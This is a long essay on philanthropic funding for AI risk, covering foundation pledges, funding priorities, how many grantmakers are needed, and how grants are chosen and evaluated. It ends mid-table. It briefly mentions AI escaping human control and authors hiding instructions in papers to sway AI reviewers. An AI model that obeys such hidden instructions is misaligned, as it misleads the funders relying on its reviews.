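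In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for AI resilience and health together, without setting a deadline or saying how it would split the money. The foundation says Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026. His appointment may lead it to spend more on model safety, but it has not published a budget for each area.

OpenAI, the company, has a separate cyber defence programme that is easy to confuse with the foundation's work because both involve $1 billion. The programme offers subsidised AI security tools, training and technical help to American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and non-profits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Most of this support is a discount on OpenAI's own products, not a grant that recipients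 can spend as they like. If OpenAI values the discount at the normal price of those products, it costs the company less than the stated amount. The programme should not be counted in totals of philanthropic spending.

### What deserves the money

Donors who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about what to fund.

#### Reducing risk without slowing companies down

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, favours helping AI companies "do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". The argument is that a company in a race is much more likely to adopt a safety measure that barely slows it down, and that these companies are building the dangerous systems now, whether or not donors approve.

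Critics call this motivated reasoning, according to Transformer, because the approach suits people who own shares in AI companies. The philosopher Leif Wenar doubts that any company can resist competitive pressure for long unless the whole industry is accountable. If he is right, companies will readily adopt cheap safety measures but drop expensive ones when a rival gets ahead.

#### Slowing or stopping development

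Groups such as PauseAI and MIRI want governments to slow or halt development of the most advanced AI. They think AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, so more safety research will not be enough without more time.

This is cheap compared with laboratory research, because the money goes mainly to campaigners, writers and meetings with politicians. A few million dollars would be a large increase for most such groups. Transformer predicts that they will receive little of the Anthropic money. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead think the group's methods don't work. Many people in AI policy worry that a pause in one country would let another take the lead.

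An unsure donor has a reason to give at least something here, because most other AI donors have a financial interest in the opposite policy. An extra dollar is therefore less likely to replace one that someone else would have given.

#### Making society more resilient

Supporters of resilience argue that some developer will eventually release a dangerous model, so safeguards at a few American companies can't be the only defence. Disease monitoring and secure water systems would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

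Better defences could give companies an excuse to relax their own safeguards. This effect is probably small, since companies would still face lawsuits, regulation and public anger after a disaster. Resilience also offers little protection against the danger that worries many alignment researchers most, an AI system that escapes human control and can adapt to whatever defences people build.

#### Causes outside AI

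Malaria is a good test of the case for spending the money elsewhere. In 2019 the Lancet Commission on Malaria Eradication estimated that an extra $2 billion a year could help end the disease within a generation. Philanthropic funders expect to spend about that much on AI risk in 2026. Health workers know how to distribute bed nets and medicines, and researchers can measure how many children survive.

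The comparison depends on how much AI grants reduce the chance of disaster. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, roughly GiveWell's estimate, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. The world has about 8 billion people, so $1 billion spent on AI risk would save as many on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 40,000. People who think the risk is 10% find it easy to believe that good research could do this. But nobody can measure such a small change, and bad grants could achieve nothing or increase the risk.

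For a very large donor, the answer also depends on how much money each field can use well. The first $1 billion for AI risk might do more good than the same amount spent on bed nets, but the seventh might do less because it would fund weaker projects. Donors who care mainly about AI therefore have good reason to support other causes as well, at least until the field has grown.

### Large projects and the danger of lower standards

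Few proposals for spending billions on AI risk have a detailed budget. In October 2026 neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation had published detailed plans for its largest funds, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The most developed ideas fall into three groups.

One use for large funds is public infrastructure, such as a national early warning system for disease. SecureBio's grant should show what a larger system would cost and how well it would work, which governments and donors would need to know before building one.

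Another way to help the field absorb more money is to create organisations. Ransohoff proposed a charity version of Y Combinator, the start-up investor, that would train founders and give them their first funding. This would address the shortage of founders directly but slowly, because most new groups need a year or two before they can use millions of dollars well.

The simplest option is to give people cash. Anthropic has suggested payments to particular groups of people, and Elon Musk plans to give every American child one SpaceX share through the government's Trump Accounts, for a total of more than $11 billion. Cash payments can absorb almost any sum and may help people who lose their jobs to AI, but they do nothing to prevent an AI system from causing a catastrophe.

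Sceptics worry that pressure to spend will lower standards. Impact investing, which aims to do good and make a profit, is a discouraging precedent. Its reported assets grew from about $0.6 trillion in 2019 to $1.6 trillion in 2024. In a 2025 survey by the Global Impact Investing Network, the sector's main association, 90% of investors were satisfied with the good they were doing, 35% thought they did better than their peers, and none thought they did worse. About 71% saw exaggerated claims as a problem for the industry, but only 10% saw them as a problem in their own organisation.

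These answers show that a field can nearly triple in size without learning who is doing well. AI safety could easily do the same, because its results are hard to measure and many grantees and funders know each other. The answers don't prove that growth lowered standards, since investors may have been just as satisfied with their own performance in 2019.

The low acceptance rates in AI safety suggest that programmes have some room to grow before standards fall too far. If a programme accepts three of every 100 applicants, the next three may be nearly as good. Donors could test this by funding a sample of applicants just below the cutoff and comparing their work two years later with that of people just above it.

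#### Preparing before the money arrives

In response to Ransohoff, Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly warned that the new money could overwhelm charities because too few are equipped to use it. To prepare, GiveDirectly began addressing obstacles such as recipients' lack of phones before the large gifts came, because buying and distributing phones takes longer than transferring money.

AI safety groups can prepare too, though their main obstacle, the shortage of senior researchers, is harder to remove. A group can give promising staff small teams to manage now, so they are ready to run larger ones in 2028. It can also negotiate access to models and computing power before hiring the people who will use them.

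SecureBio has already done something like this. It built a laboratory larger than it could afford to run, so when the OpenAI Foundation's grant arrived, it could start expanding by ordering supplies. Money spent on this kind of preparation may be wasted if the large grants never come. Current funders can take that risk more easily than a small charity can. They can pay for spare capacity and an extra layer of managers while the new donors are still waiting to sell their shares.

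## How many grantmakers are needed and how to organise them

Giving away $7 billion a year for work on AI risk would take roughly 600 to 1,500 staff if new funders were staffed like Coefficient Giving or the Gates Foundation. Perhaps 150 of them would need to know AI safety well enough to judge a research plan. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants now. Donors could hire fewer staff if they made larger grants or gave the money to organisations that already have experienced grantmakers.

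### Ransohoff's arithmetic

Ransohoff starts with $50 billion of giving a year. In grants of $1 million each, that is 50,000 grants. She assumes 100 staff for every $1 billion, which gives 5,000 staff, each handling ten grants a year. If the average grant were $10 million, there would be only 5,000 grants, and 500 people could handle them at the same rate. Her calculation amounts to this:

staff = yearly giving ÷ (average grant × grants per person)

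It assumes a $10 million grant takes no more work than a $1 million grant. If work rose in proportion to the money, donors would need 5,000 staff whatever the size of the grants.

For $7 billion a year, the same formula gives 700 staff making 7,000 grants of $1 million, or 70 staff making 700 grants of $10 million. The first is hard to imagine in a field with about 1,400 full-time workers, because it would mean five grants per worker. Much of the money would have to go out in large grants anyway, to whole organisations or for equipment and computing power.

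### What a grants officer does

A grants officer usually hears about a project from a contact or through an application, then talks to the person who would lead it. She also spends time reading the proposals she turns down, several for each one she funds.

If a project looks promising, the grantmaker investigates it. She reads the plan and the team's earlier work, checks the budget, interviews the leaders and asks outside experts for their private opinions. She also tries to find out whether the project would go ahead without her grant. Then she writes up the case for whoever has to approve it.

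After approval, administrators confirm the recipient's legal status, draft an agreement and send the money. The officer talks to the grantee every few months and deals with changes of plan. At the end she reads the final report and decides whether to renew the grant.

The table gives illustrative times for a two-year grant to a research group.

| Stage | Calendar time | Hours for $1 million | Hours for $10 million |
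|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the project and first calls | 1–2 weeks | 5 | 15 |
| Reading proposals she turns down | – | 10 | 10 |
| Investigation | 3–6 weeks | 40 | 120 |
| Written case and decision | 1–2 weeks | 15 | 30 |
| Legal checks and payment | 2–4 weeks | 10 | 15 |
| Following progress | 2 years | 20 | 60 |
| Final report and renewal | 1–2 weeks | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 110 | 270 |

Someone who works 1,800 hours a year and handles ten grants has 180 hours for each. A $1 million grant would take 110 of those hours and leave 70 for strategy, management and meetings, so Ransohoff's figure of ten grants a year is reasonable for grants of that size.

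Her figure for larger grants looks too low. In this example, a $10 million grant takes about two and a half times as much work as a $1 million grant, because there are more people to interview and more can go wrong. On that basis, $50 billion a year in $10 million grants would need about 1,200 staff instead of 500, and $7 billion would need about 170 instead of 70. Larger grants still take only about a quarter as much staff time per dollar, but a mistake costs ten times as much.

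The first payment comes 7 to 14 weeks after first contact, and much of that time is spent waiting for replies, approvals and signatures. A funder can shorten this, as Coefficient did when it made a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman in 12 days. The estimate in the table for a grant that size is 180 hours of work between first contact and payment, more than one person could do in 12 days. Coefficient either put several people on the grant or accepted less investigation than the estimate includes.

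### Staff at existing funders

The next table applies the ratios of three real funders to $7 billion a year.

| Funder | Yearly grants | Staff | Grants per person | Staff for $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $2 billion | about 180 | $11 million | 630 |
| Gates Foundation | $9 billion | 1,000–2,000 | $4.5–9 million | 780–1,560 |
| Musk Foundation, 2025 | almost $400 million | 3 directors | about $130 million | about 50 |

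Coefficient's ratio is very close to Ransohoff's assumption of 100 staff per $1 billion. The Gates Foundation needs more people partly because it works with governments in many countries and manages large health programmes.

The Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's private foundation, gives away far more per person, but it avoids most of the work of choosing grants. *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reports that more than $310 million of its 2025 giving went to a non-profit that Musk himself set up to run a school in Texas. Another $20 million went into a donor-advised fund. That leaves less than $70 million, or about $23 million for each director, and at that rate it would take 300 people to give away $7 billion. Musk reported working about one hour a week for the foundation. The foundation has $16 billion in assets, and its grants came to less than half of the 5% that the law requires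 it to give away each year, although it can make up a shortfall the following year.

These ratios count everyone on the staff or board. Coefficient's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and gave more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, giving $7 billion would take 150 investigators. Hazell reported that the team had tripled in size over the year and that its grants had grown almost as fast, from $40 million in 2024, with no obvious fall in the good done per dollar. He was recruiting grantmakers when he wrote this, and nobody can measure the good done by a safety grant within a year. Still, the figures suggest the team had been short of staff rather than projects. Tyler John, who used to work at Coefficient, has also written that he often saw good proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them.

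The time needed to find and train staff is a bigger obstacle than their pay. At $250,000 to $500,000 each, 630 people would cost about $160 million to $315 million a year, or 2% to 5% of the grants. Coefficient, however, has taken about ten years to reach 180 staff.

### Reich's trilemma

A donor can usually have only two of three things: effective giving, a fortune spent within her lifetime and a small staff. Reich calls this a trilemma. A donor who wants to give away $2 billion a year and investigate each grant properly needs something like Coefficient's 180 people. With ten people, she could keep the same standard and give away about $110 million a year, but a large fortune would then grow faster than she spent it. Or the ten people could give away the whole $2 billion, at $200 million each, with very little idea of what most of it would achieve.

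In the Asterisk discussion, Reich proposed giving the money to intermediaries. He named Coefficient; Blue Meridian, which pools money from several donors; and Recoding America, which works on making government more effective. The donor can keep a small staff because the intermediary employs the experts. Buffett did this when he gave his shares to the Gates Foundation.

Giving through an existing organisation solves the donor's problem but only part of the field's. If someone gave Coefficient another $1 billion a year, it would need about 90 more people at its present ratio, and it would recruit them from the same small group as everyone else. Sharing an organisation does save some work, because two donors who fund the same research need only one expert to read the proposal. But Berger expects new donors to allocate well under half of their money on the advice of existing organisations like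 his, partly because the OpenAI Foundation makes its own decisions.

MacKenzie Scott may be an exception to the trilemma. She has given more than $26 billion since 2019, mostly in large grants that charities can spend as they like. This saves work after the grant, because nobody has to approve budget changes or check progress against a detailed plan. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys charities about their funders, followed the recipients for three years, and 90% reported benefits such as stronger finances and expanded programmes. *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy* (Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz, 2026) cites this as proof that charities can absorb large gifts. The survey does show that the money didn't overwhelm the recipients, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people they helped, since almost any charity would report stronger finances after a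 large gift.

Scott's method also relies on established charities with public records. An adviser can learn a lot about a food bank from its accounts and reputation. A new AI safety group may have three employees and no results yet, so the funder has to judge the people and the plan.

### Five ways to organise the work

Donors can combine these approaches, and most large ones probably will.

| Approach | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
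|---|---|---|---|
| Large staff of one's own | 2–5% of grants | Years to build, then weeks or months per grant | Slow approvals, and a staff that outlives its purpose |
| Regranting to an institution | The institution's overheads and a few staff to choose it | Months | The institution funds what it already knows |
| Individual regrantors | Small fees and central checks | Days or weeks | Many small grants, often to people the regrantors know |
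| Pooled fund | Shared between donors | Months | Donors agree only on safe choices |
| New independent grantmaker | $2.5–5 million a year for ten people | One or two years to get going | Untested judgement, and dependence on one donor |

#### A large staff of one's own

A permanent staff can build up knowledge that an occasional adviser never gets. An officer who has funded ten interpretability projects can recognise when the eleventh repeats an earlier failure. Having a permanent staff also lets the donor keep control of the strategy.

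Reich advised donors not to set up a family foundation unless they intend to hire experts in the fields where they want to work. But he worried that the OpenAI Foundation might stay too small, and said it should not be afraid to hire if it wants to give away $100 billion quickly.

#### Regranting to institutions

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Simons Foundation, a large funder of mathematics and basic science, in a $15 million programme to help mathematicians study results produced by AI. OpenAI is contributing $5 million. The Simons Foundation will run the programme and distribute the money, partly through an open call for proposals, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). The two companies did not have to hire anyone to judge mathematics grants, and applicants deal with a funder they already know.

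AI safety could use more arrangements like this where its work overlaps with an older field, such as cryptography, economics or the study of infectious diseases. Institutions in these fields have reviewers and payment systems, but they may favour the kind of research they have always funded. A donor can reduce that risk by agreeing with the institution at the start on what the money is for and including a few people from AI safety among the reviewers.

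#### Individual regrantors

Regrantors can find little-known people and move quickly, but they are much harder to use for very large sums. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors and grant recommenders made grants that averaged about $185,000. Spending $7 billion a year through grants of that size would require about 38,000 grants a year.

A large funder could instead use regrantors as scouts. The regrantors would make first grants of $50,000 or $200,000, and the central staff would investigate only the projects that did well enough to need millions.

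#### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one account and one team chooses the grants. This suits donors who share an aim but give too little to employ their own experts. At Coefficient's ratio, a donor who gives $20 million a year would need about two people, too few to cover alignment, policy and biosecurity.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors paid for the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute managed at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Meridian Institute has since disbanded, Observer reported. A pooled fund protects grantees if one donor leaves, but they still depend on the fund's manager. Donors can choose a second organisation in advance that could take over the grants.

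#### New independent grantmakers

New grantmakers can fund projects that existing ones miss. Most of the large AI safety funders worry mainly about losing control of advanced AI. A grantmaker who worries more about a small group using AI to seize power, for example, would choose different projects. If that grantmaker turns out to be right, the field will have benefited from funders using different criteria.

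A new group with ten staff could give away about $110 million a year once it worked as efficiently as Coefficient. The field would need more than 60 such groups to distribute $7 billion, and it doesn't have 60 people ready to lead them. A few would still be valuable, because they would show whether Coefficient is turning down good projects. They would also compete with it for staff.

The choice between these approaches depends mostly on how much the donor has to give. Someone with $2 billion a year to give has enough work to justify building a full staff. Someone with $20 million can get better advice by joining a pooled fund or paying an existing grantmaker, and can keep a small part of the money for projects that no one else would support.

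### How the OpenAI Foundation is growing

The OpenAI Foundation is trying to build a large grantmaking staff and spend large sums at the same time.

| Year | Grants | How it made them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.6 million | – |
| 2024 | $7.6 million | One employee on the tax filing |
| 2025 | about $41 million | Mainly one open call for community groups |
| 2026 | $1 billion approved in eight months | New programme staff, and a second open call |

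The first two rows come from the 2024 tax filing for OpenAI's non-profit. The non-profit was much more active in 2018, with $51 million in expenses, when it was still a research laboratory. Its expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI set up a for-profit business to do the research, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

#### The first large grant round

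In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million to community groups, and about 3,000 organisations applied. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board chose the recipients, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). In December, 208 organisations received $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each. The remaining $9.5 million followed in a second set of grants, described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

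The foundation ran the programme again in 2026. It opened applications on 15 June and about 15 weeks later, on 1 October, announced $50 million for 163 groups, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant rose to about $307,000. Recipients can spend the money as they choose, which saves the foundation follow-up work. Some grants went to organisations that support others, including the American Journalism Project, which invests in local newsrooms, and the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 news organisations.

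Open calls with outside reviewers let a foundation with hardly any staff make hundreds of grants, but they are a poor way to spend billions. $1 billion would pay for more than 3,200 grants of $307,000 each, and choosing them would mean reading tens of thousands of applications.

Other funders thought the early grants were far too small for the foundation's wealth. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called them "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its 2025 grants came to about 0.02% of the total. Howard's criticism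 is fair relative to that wealth, but the foundation could not easily spend shares in an unlisted company, and it had almost nobody to choose good grants.

#### The billion-dollar year

The foundation pledged in March 2026 to give at least $1 billion over the next year. According to TMTPost's figures, it has approved that much but paid out only part of it, as is normal for multi-year grants. Comparisons with other funders therefore need to distinguish money approved from money paid. Reich warned in July that the foundation could legally meet its pledge by moving the money into a donor-advised fund. Berger expected the foundation to say it was not allowed to do this, and the grants it has announced suggest that it has not done so.

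Observer named five leaders in its report on the March hiring, only one of whom came from a large grantmaker. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the health programme, had been a managing director at Coefficient. Wojciech Zaremba, head of AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, head of work with civil society, came from OpenAI. Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter, and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, had founded Depth Ventures. The board was also looking for an executive director.

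In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as small and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations to build the systems for making grants on a new scale. By Ransohoff's ratio, granting $1 billion a year takes about 100 staff. The foundation managed with a smaller team partly by approving very large programmes, such as $250 million for work on jobs and the economy. Choosing the final recipients of that money may take much more work.

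The 14 vacancies on the OpenAI Foundation's website show how many different skills the work needs. Five are in accounting, communications and grant administration, and only one is for a program officer in AI model safety. All 14 are in San Francisco, where the foundation has to compete with AI companies for staff.

Some of the new jobs would have had no purpose at an older foundation. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* describes a position for someone to buy, rent and finance computing power for grantees and manage access to OpenAI's own models. A single agreement could supply dozens of research groups, so computing power is one of the few things a small staff can fund on a very large scale.

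If the OpenAI Foundation ever had to meet the payout rule for private foundations, it would have to pay out about $11 billion a year at OpenAI's March valuation. At Coefficient's ratio of staff to grant spending, it would need about 1,000 staff.

### Who should do the job

A good grants officer has to tell a promising plan from one that only sounds promising. In AI safety this usually takes some research experience, because a proposal can look impressive and still repeat work that failed two years ago. She also needs a wide network, the confidence to turn people down and the willingness to change her mind. Much of the job is persuading people to start projects that nobody has proposed.

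Junior staff can do much of this work, including researching neglected topics, interviewing experts, looking for founders and turning rough ideas into budgets. Jake Mendel, of Coefficient's technical AI safety team, has written that its strategy is underdeveloped and that even junior grantmakers can help shape it. By his account, the largest funder in the field has been making decisions with an incomplete strategy.

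#### Competition for the same people

Most people who could evaluate AI safety research could also do it, so moving a senior researcher into grantmaking means losing her research, which matters more when the field is short of supervisors. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much better she is at choosing grants than the next candidate. If she directs $47 million a year and her grants are 10% better, the gain is equivalent to $4.7 million of extra funding, which is probably more than her own research costs. If they are only 1% better, the gain is $470,000, and she should probably keep doing research.

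Funders also hire from each other. Trefethen's move from Coefficient gave the OpenAI Foundation someone who already knew how to run a large health programme, but the total number of grantmakers did not grow until Coefficient had trained a replacement. A team with three investigators loses a third of its capacity when one leaves. New donors could help by paying for training places at existing funders and then hiring the people who finish.

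AI companies pay far more than any foundation. The Ford Foundation recently advertised for an associate director of responsible AI solutions at $181,000 to $202,000, according to Tech Jobs for Good's *Ford Foundation Jobs*. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold much more and recent ones much less. A non-profit can raise salaries, but it has no shares to offer, so it can't match the chance of becoming very rich.

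The same wealth could make hiring easier after spring 2027, when most of the lock-up ends. People who have made a fortune can afford to take an ordinary salary, and some of them know the technology better than anyone now working in grantmaking. They would have to learn the rest of the job, and their fortunes might still be in AI shares.

#### The dispute over non-profit experience

Ransohoff's donors believe their goals need the talent and pace of a technology company. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz object that this overlooks people who already do the work. They point out that the United States has 1.8 million non-profits, and many raise their whole budget from scratch every year, which teaches them to be disciplined and adaptable. They advise new donors to ask an experienced program officer which organisations she would fund with twice the budget. Countryman-Quiroz runs a job-training charity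 and Simkoff sits on its board, so they would gain if donors agreed with them.

Their case is strong for causes such as job training and health care, where good organisations exist and mainly need money. Donors who want to help people who lose their jobs to AI should probably start there. But spreading the money among small charities would need even more grantmakers. Giving away $50 billion in grants of $250,000 would take 200,000 grants, and 20,000 staff if each person handled ten. A funder could avoid this by using a formula to set the grants, as the Ford Foundation did in 1955, or by giving through community foundations that already know the charities.

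The case is weaker for technical AI safety, because running a food bank doesn't prepare anyone to judge an experiment on deceptive behaviour in AI models. But most jobs at a large funder don't require that skill. If Coefficient's ratios held, a $7 billion funder would have about 630 staff, and the technical team's workload suggests that only about 150 would need to investigate grants. The other 480 would handle contracts, payments, accounts, recruitment and other support. People from universities, foundations and charities have years of experience in these jobs, which a technology executive would have to learn.

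A foundation can also make the reverse mistake of hiring experienced administrators first, because they are easier to find, and end up with careful procedures but nobody who understands the research. The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission avoided both mistakes by hiring Wickliffe Rose, who was good at working with people, and giving him young doctors who knew the medicine.

### What AI can do in reviewing applications

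Funders can already use AI to summarise applications, translate them, compare budgets, search for earlier work and draft agreements. Charities were using it for similar jobs in 2026. Among recipients of the OpenAI Foundation's community grants, Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance was testing AI tools for taking in new cases, and the Rural Opportunity Institute used AI for back-office work while helping rural schools claim public money for mental health services. The foundation reports that the schools doubled their income from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, but it does not separate the effect of AI from that of the institute's staff.

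AI would save a useful but limited amount of time on each grant. In the earlier example, reading rejected proposals, writing up the case, legal checks and the final report take 45 of the 110 hours for a $1 million grant. If AI did three quarters of that work, the grant would take about 76 hours, or 31% less. For a $10 million grant, the saving would be about 21%, because more of the time goes on talking to the team, outside experts and the grantee after the money has arrived.

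AI could also help investigate grant proposals. It can check whether a proposed experiment repeats published work, look for errors in a calculation, or run a small version of the experiment before the funder decides. This would be much better than judging a proposal from its written plan alone.

Deciding what matters is harder. The Simons Foundation's programme exists because AI can now produce mathematical proofs faster than mathematicians can work out what they mean. A computer program can check every step of a proof, but people still have to explain its strategy, importance and uses. Grant proposals can't even be checked by a program, because no program can confirm that a new think tank will influence a law or that its founder will keep her staff. Much of the evidence on such questions is also private. A former colleague may tell a grants officer on the phone that someone is brilliant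 but impossible to work with, and would never put it in writing.

Applicants use AI as well, so a well-written proposal is no longer much evidence of a capable team. The extra applications can also take more time to read than AI saves. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year from September 2025, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers to give a favourable review. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 such papers in 2025.

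A funder can test an AI reviewer by having it rank the funder's past applications with the decisions removed. The most informative cases are projects that did well despite the staff's doubts, since a system that only copies the staff's opinions will underrate them too. The applications have to be recent, because the model's training data may include the results of older grants. Until a system passes, funders can use it to sort and summarise applications but have a person read a random sample of those it ranks lowest.

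## How to choose grants and check their results

Funders of AI safety work rarely know which of their past grants were good. The few published checks cover mostly small grants and suggest that between a third and three quarters of them worked as hoped, depending on how one counts. Funders can still choose better by matching the selection method to the kind of project and deciding before each grant what would count as failure.

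### Methods of selection

#### Open calls for proposals

In an open call, the funder describes the work it wants and asks for short outlines. It then invites the best applicants to send full proposals, and reviewers choose among those. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months in 2025, and applicants began with a 300-word outline. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and kept the first step easy, partly to find out how many researchers wanted money for such work.

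The best evidence on grantmaking errors comes from a 2015 call for proposals by the Future of Life Institute, which funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the projects might not have been funded without that money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Two of eight is a low share for the projects that ranked last, but these results are early.

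Which projects won grants depended a lot on who read the applications. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of Anthropic, argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, probably only because of him, and the panel later awarded grants to four of those.

Open calls also take a lot of staff time. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

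#### Invited grants after investigation

Funders can also look for projects themselves and investigate the promising ones. This suits large new organisations, because an open call can't attract a proposal from someone who hasn't yet thought of founding one. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find such founders, and thinks many of them now work at AI companies. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

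By the earlier estimate, a $10 million grant of this kind takes about 270 hours of staff time. The error rate is unknown. Coefficient's account of its faster process gives amounts and speeds but not how many earlier grants succeeded. Failures to fund good founders whom no grantmaker knows are even harder to count, because there are no rejected applications to check.

#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

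SFF asks several recommenders to state how much they value each further dollar for each applicant. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant's first dollar would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
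3. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, states how much he values letting each recommender allocate more of his money.
4. A computer program combines these estimates into grants, and Tallinn makes final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 for two groups. She thinks the first dollar is worth 10 points at group A and 6 points at group B, and that the value falls by one point for every $50,000 a group receives. The program gives A the first $200,000, after which another dollar is worth 6 points at either group. It then splits the last $100,000 equally, so A gets $250,000 and B gets $50,000.

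In 2025 twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, one of which gave special attention to fairness and another to freedom. The recommenders often disagreed. The six people in the Main Track recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, which trains AI safety researchers, while the three in the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 and the Freedom Track $77,000. The tracks had different aims, so these gaps don't measure disagreement exactly. But this procedure lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that others doubt, whereas a committee that needed a majority might have rejected both groups.

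SFF also makes quick "speculation grants" before a round ends, which can be partly checked against its recommenders' later judgments. It had paid out about $6.7 million this way, of which $0.6 million, or 9%, was more than the recommenders later thought right. That figure leaves out any group to which the recommenders gave nothing. It also compares two sets of opinions, so it doesn't show which projects worked.

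#### Prizes and payment for results

A prize pays for a finished piece of work. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes for ways to make an AI model report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them, though none fully solved the problem. Prizes cost the funder little, but the people who wrote the other 141 proposals were not paid for their work. Prizes also suit ideas on paper better than experiments that need expensive computing.

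The MacArthur Foundation's 100&Change competition instead gives its winner a very large grant for future work. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, MacArthur also helped put the proposals, including losing ones, into a public "Solutions Bank" where other donors could look for projects. If new AI donors shared proposals in the same way, some of them wouldn't need to run their own calls.

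Under payment for results, the funder pays only if an agreed outcome occurs, but some of these outcomes would have occurred anyway. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, considers a donation to Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models. FutureSearch estimated that without a donation, there was a 21% chance that two leading AI companies or government institutes would document using the tools in official tests by the end of 2028. With a donation of $1.96 million, the chance rose to 31%. If those forecasts are right, about two thirds of the successes a funder paid for would have happened without the donation.

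#### Large unrestricted gifts

An unrestricted gift, also called general support, lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. SFF makes most of its grants this way, but the best evidence on very large gifts comes from MacKenzie Scott's donations to causes other than AI risk. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) studied her donations in three rounds, described in Fortune (2022), The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) and *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025).

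| Published | Charities surveyed | Responses | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 700 | 277 | – |
| 2023 | 1,545 | 632 | Interviews with leaders of 40 charities |
| 2025 | More than 1,900 | 813 | Survey of 243 foundation leaders; tax filings |

The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget in the previous year. In the final round, only 2% of leaders reported a major problem with the gift. Two years after the gift, recipients' spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at similar charities, and they held twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

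A charity hits a "funding cliff" when it expands and then can't pay its new costs. Among foundation leaders, 62% named this risk as a drawback, but only 7% of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering such costs. Some recipients may still run into trouble, because even those that received money in 2020 had typically spent only about 60% of it by 2024.

The evidence on how much good the gifts did is limited. Of the leaders who started new programmes with the money, 56% called them very successful and fewer than 1% called them unsuccessful. Only 2% of recipients used a randomised trial to measure effects, and 32% collected no information on them.

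The comparison with similar charities has weaknesses too. CEP matched the two groups on budget, field and sources of income, but Scott's team had looked for stable finances and experienced leaders, so her recipients might have grown faster even without her gifts. CEP also could not test whether charities that had trouble with their gifts were less likely to reply. CEP had itself received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study. Fortune (2025) quotes CEP's caution that the full effects could take decades to understand.

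The typical recipient had 50 staff and a budget of $7 million. A donor could reasonably apply the findings to an established AI safety group of that size, but the findings are of little use in deciding whether to give $5 million to three researchers who have just left a company.

### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $1 million each. Three produce benefits the donor values at $100 million each, and the other 97 produce benefits worth $100,000 each. The total is about $310 million, and 97% of it comes from the three hits.

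A stricter filter might approve only 50 of the grants. The table assumes that the donor can spend the other $50 million elsewhere, at a benefit of $1 per dollar.

| Filter | Hits funded | Value of the grants | Value including the money saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all 100 | 3 | $310 million | $310 million |
| Fund 50, lose no hits | 3 | $305 million | $355 million |
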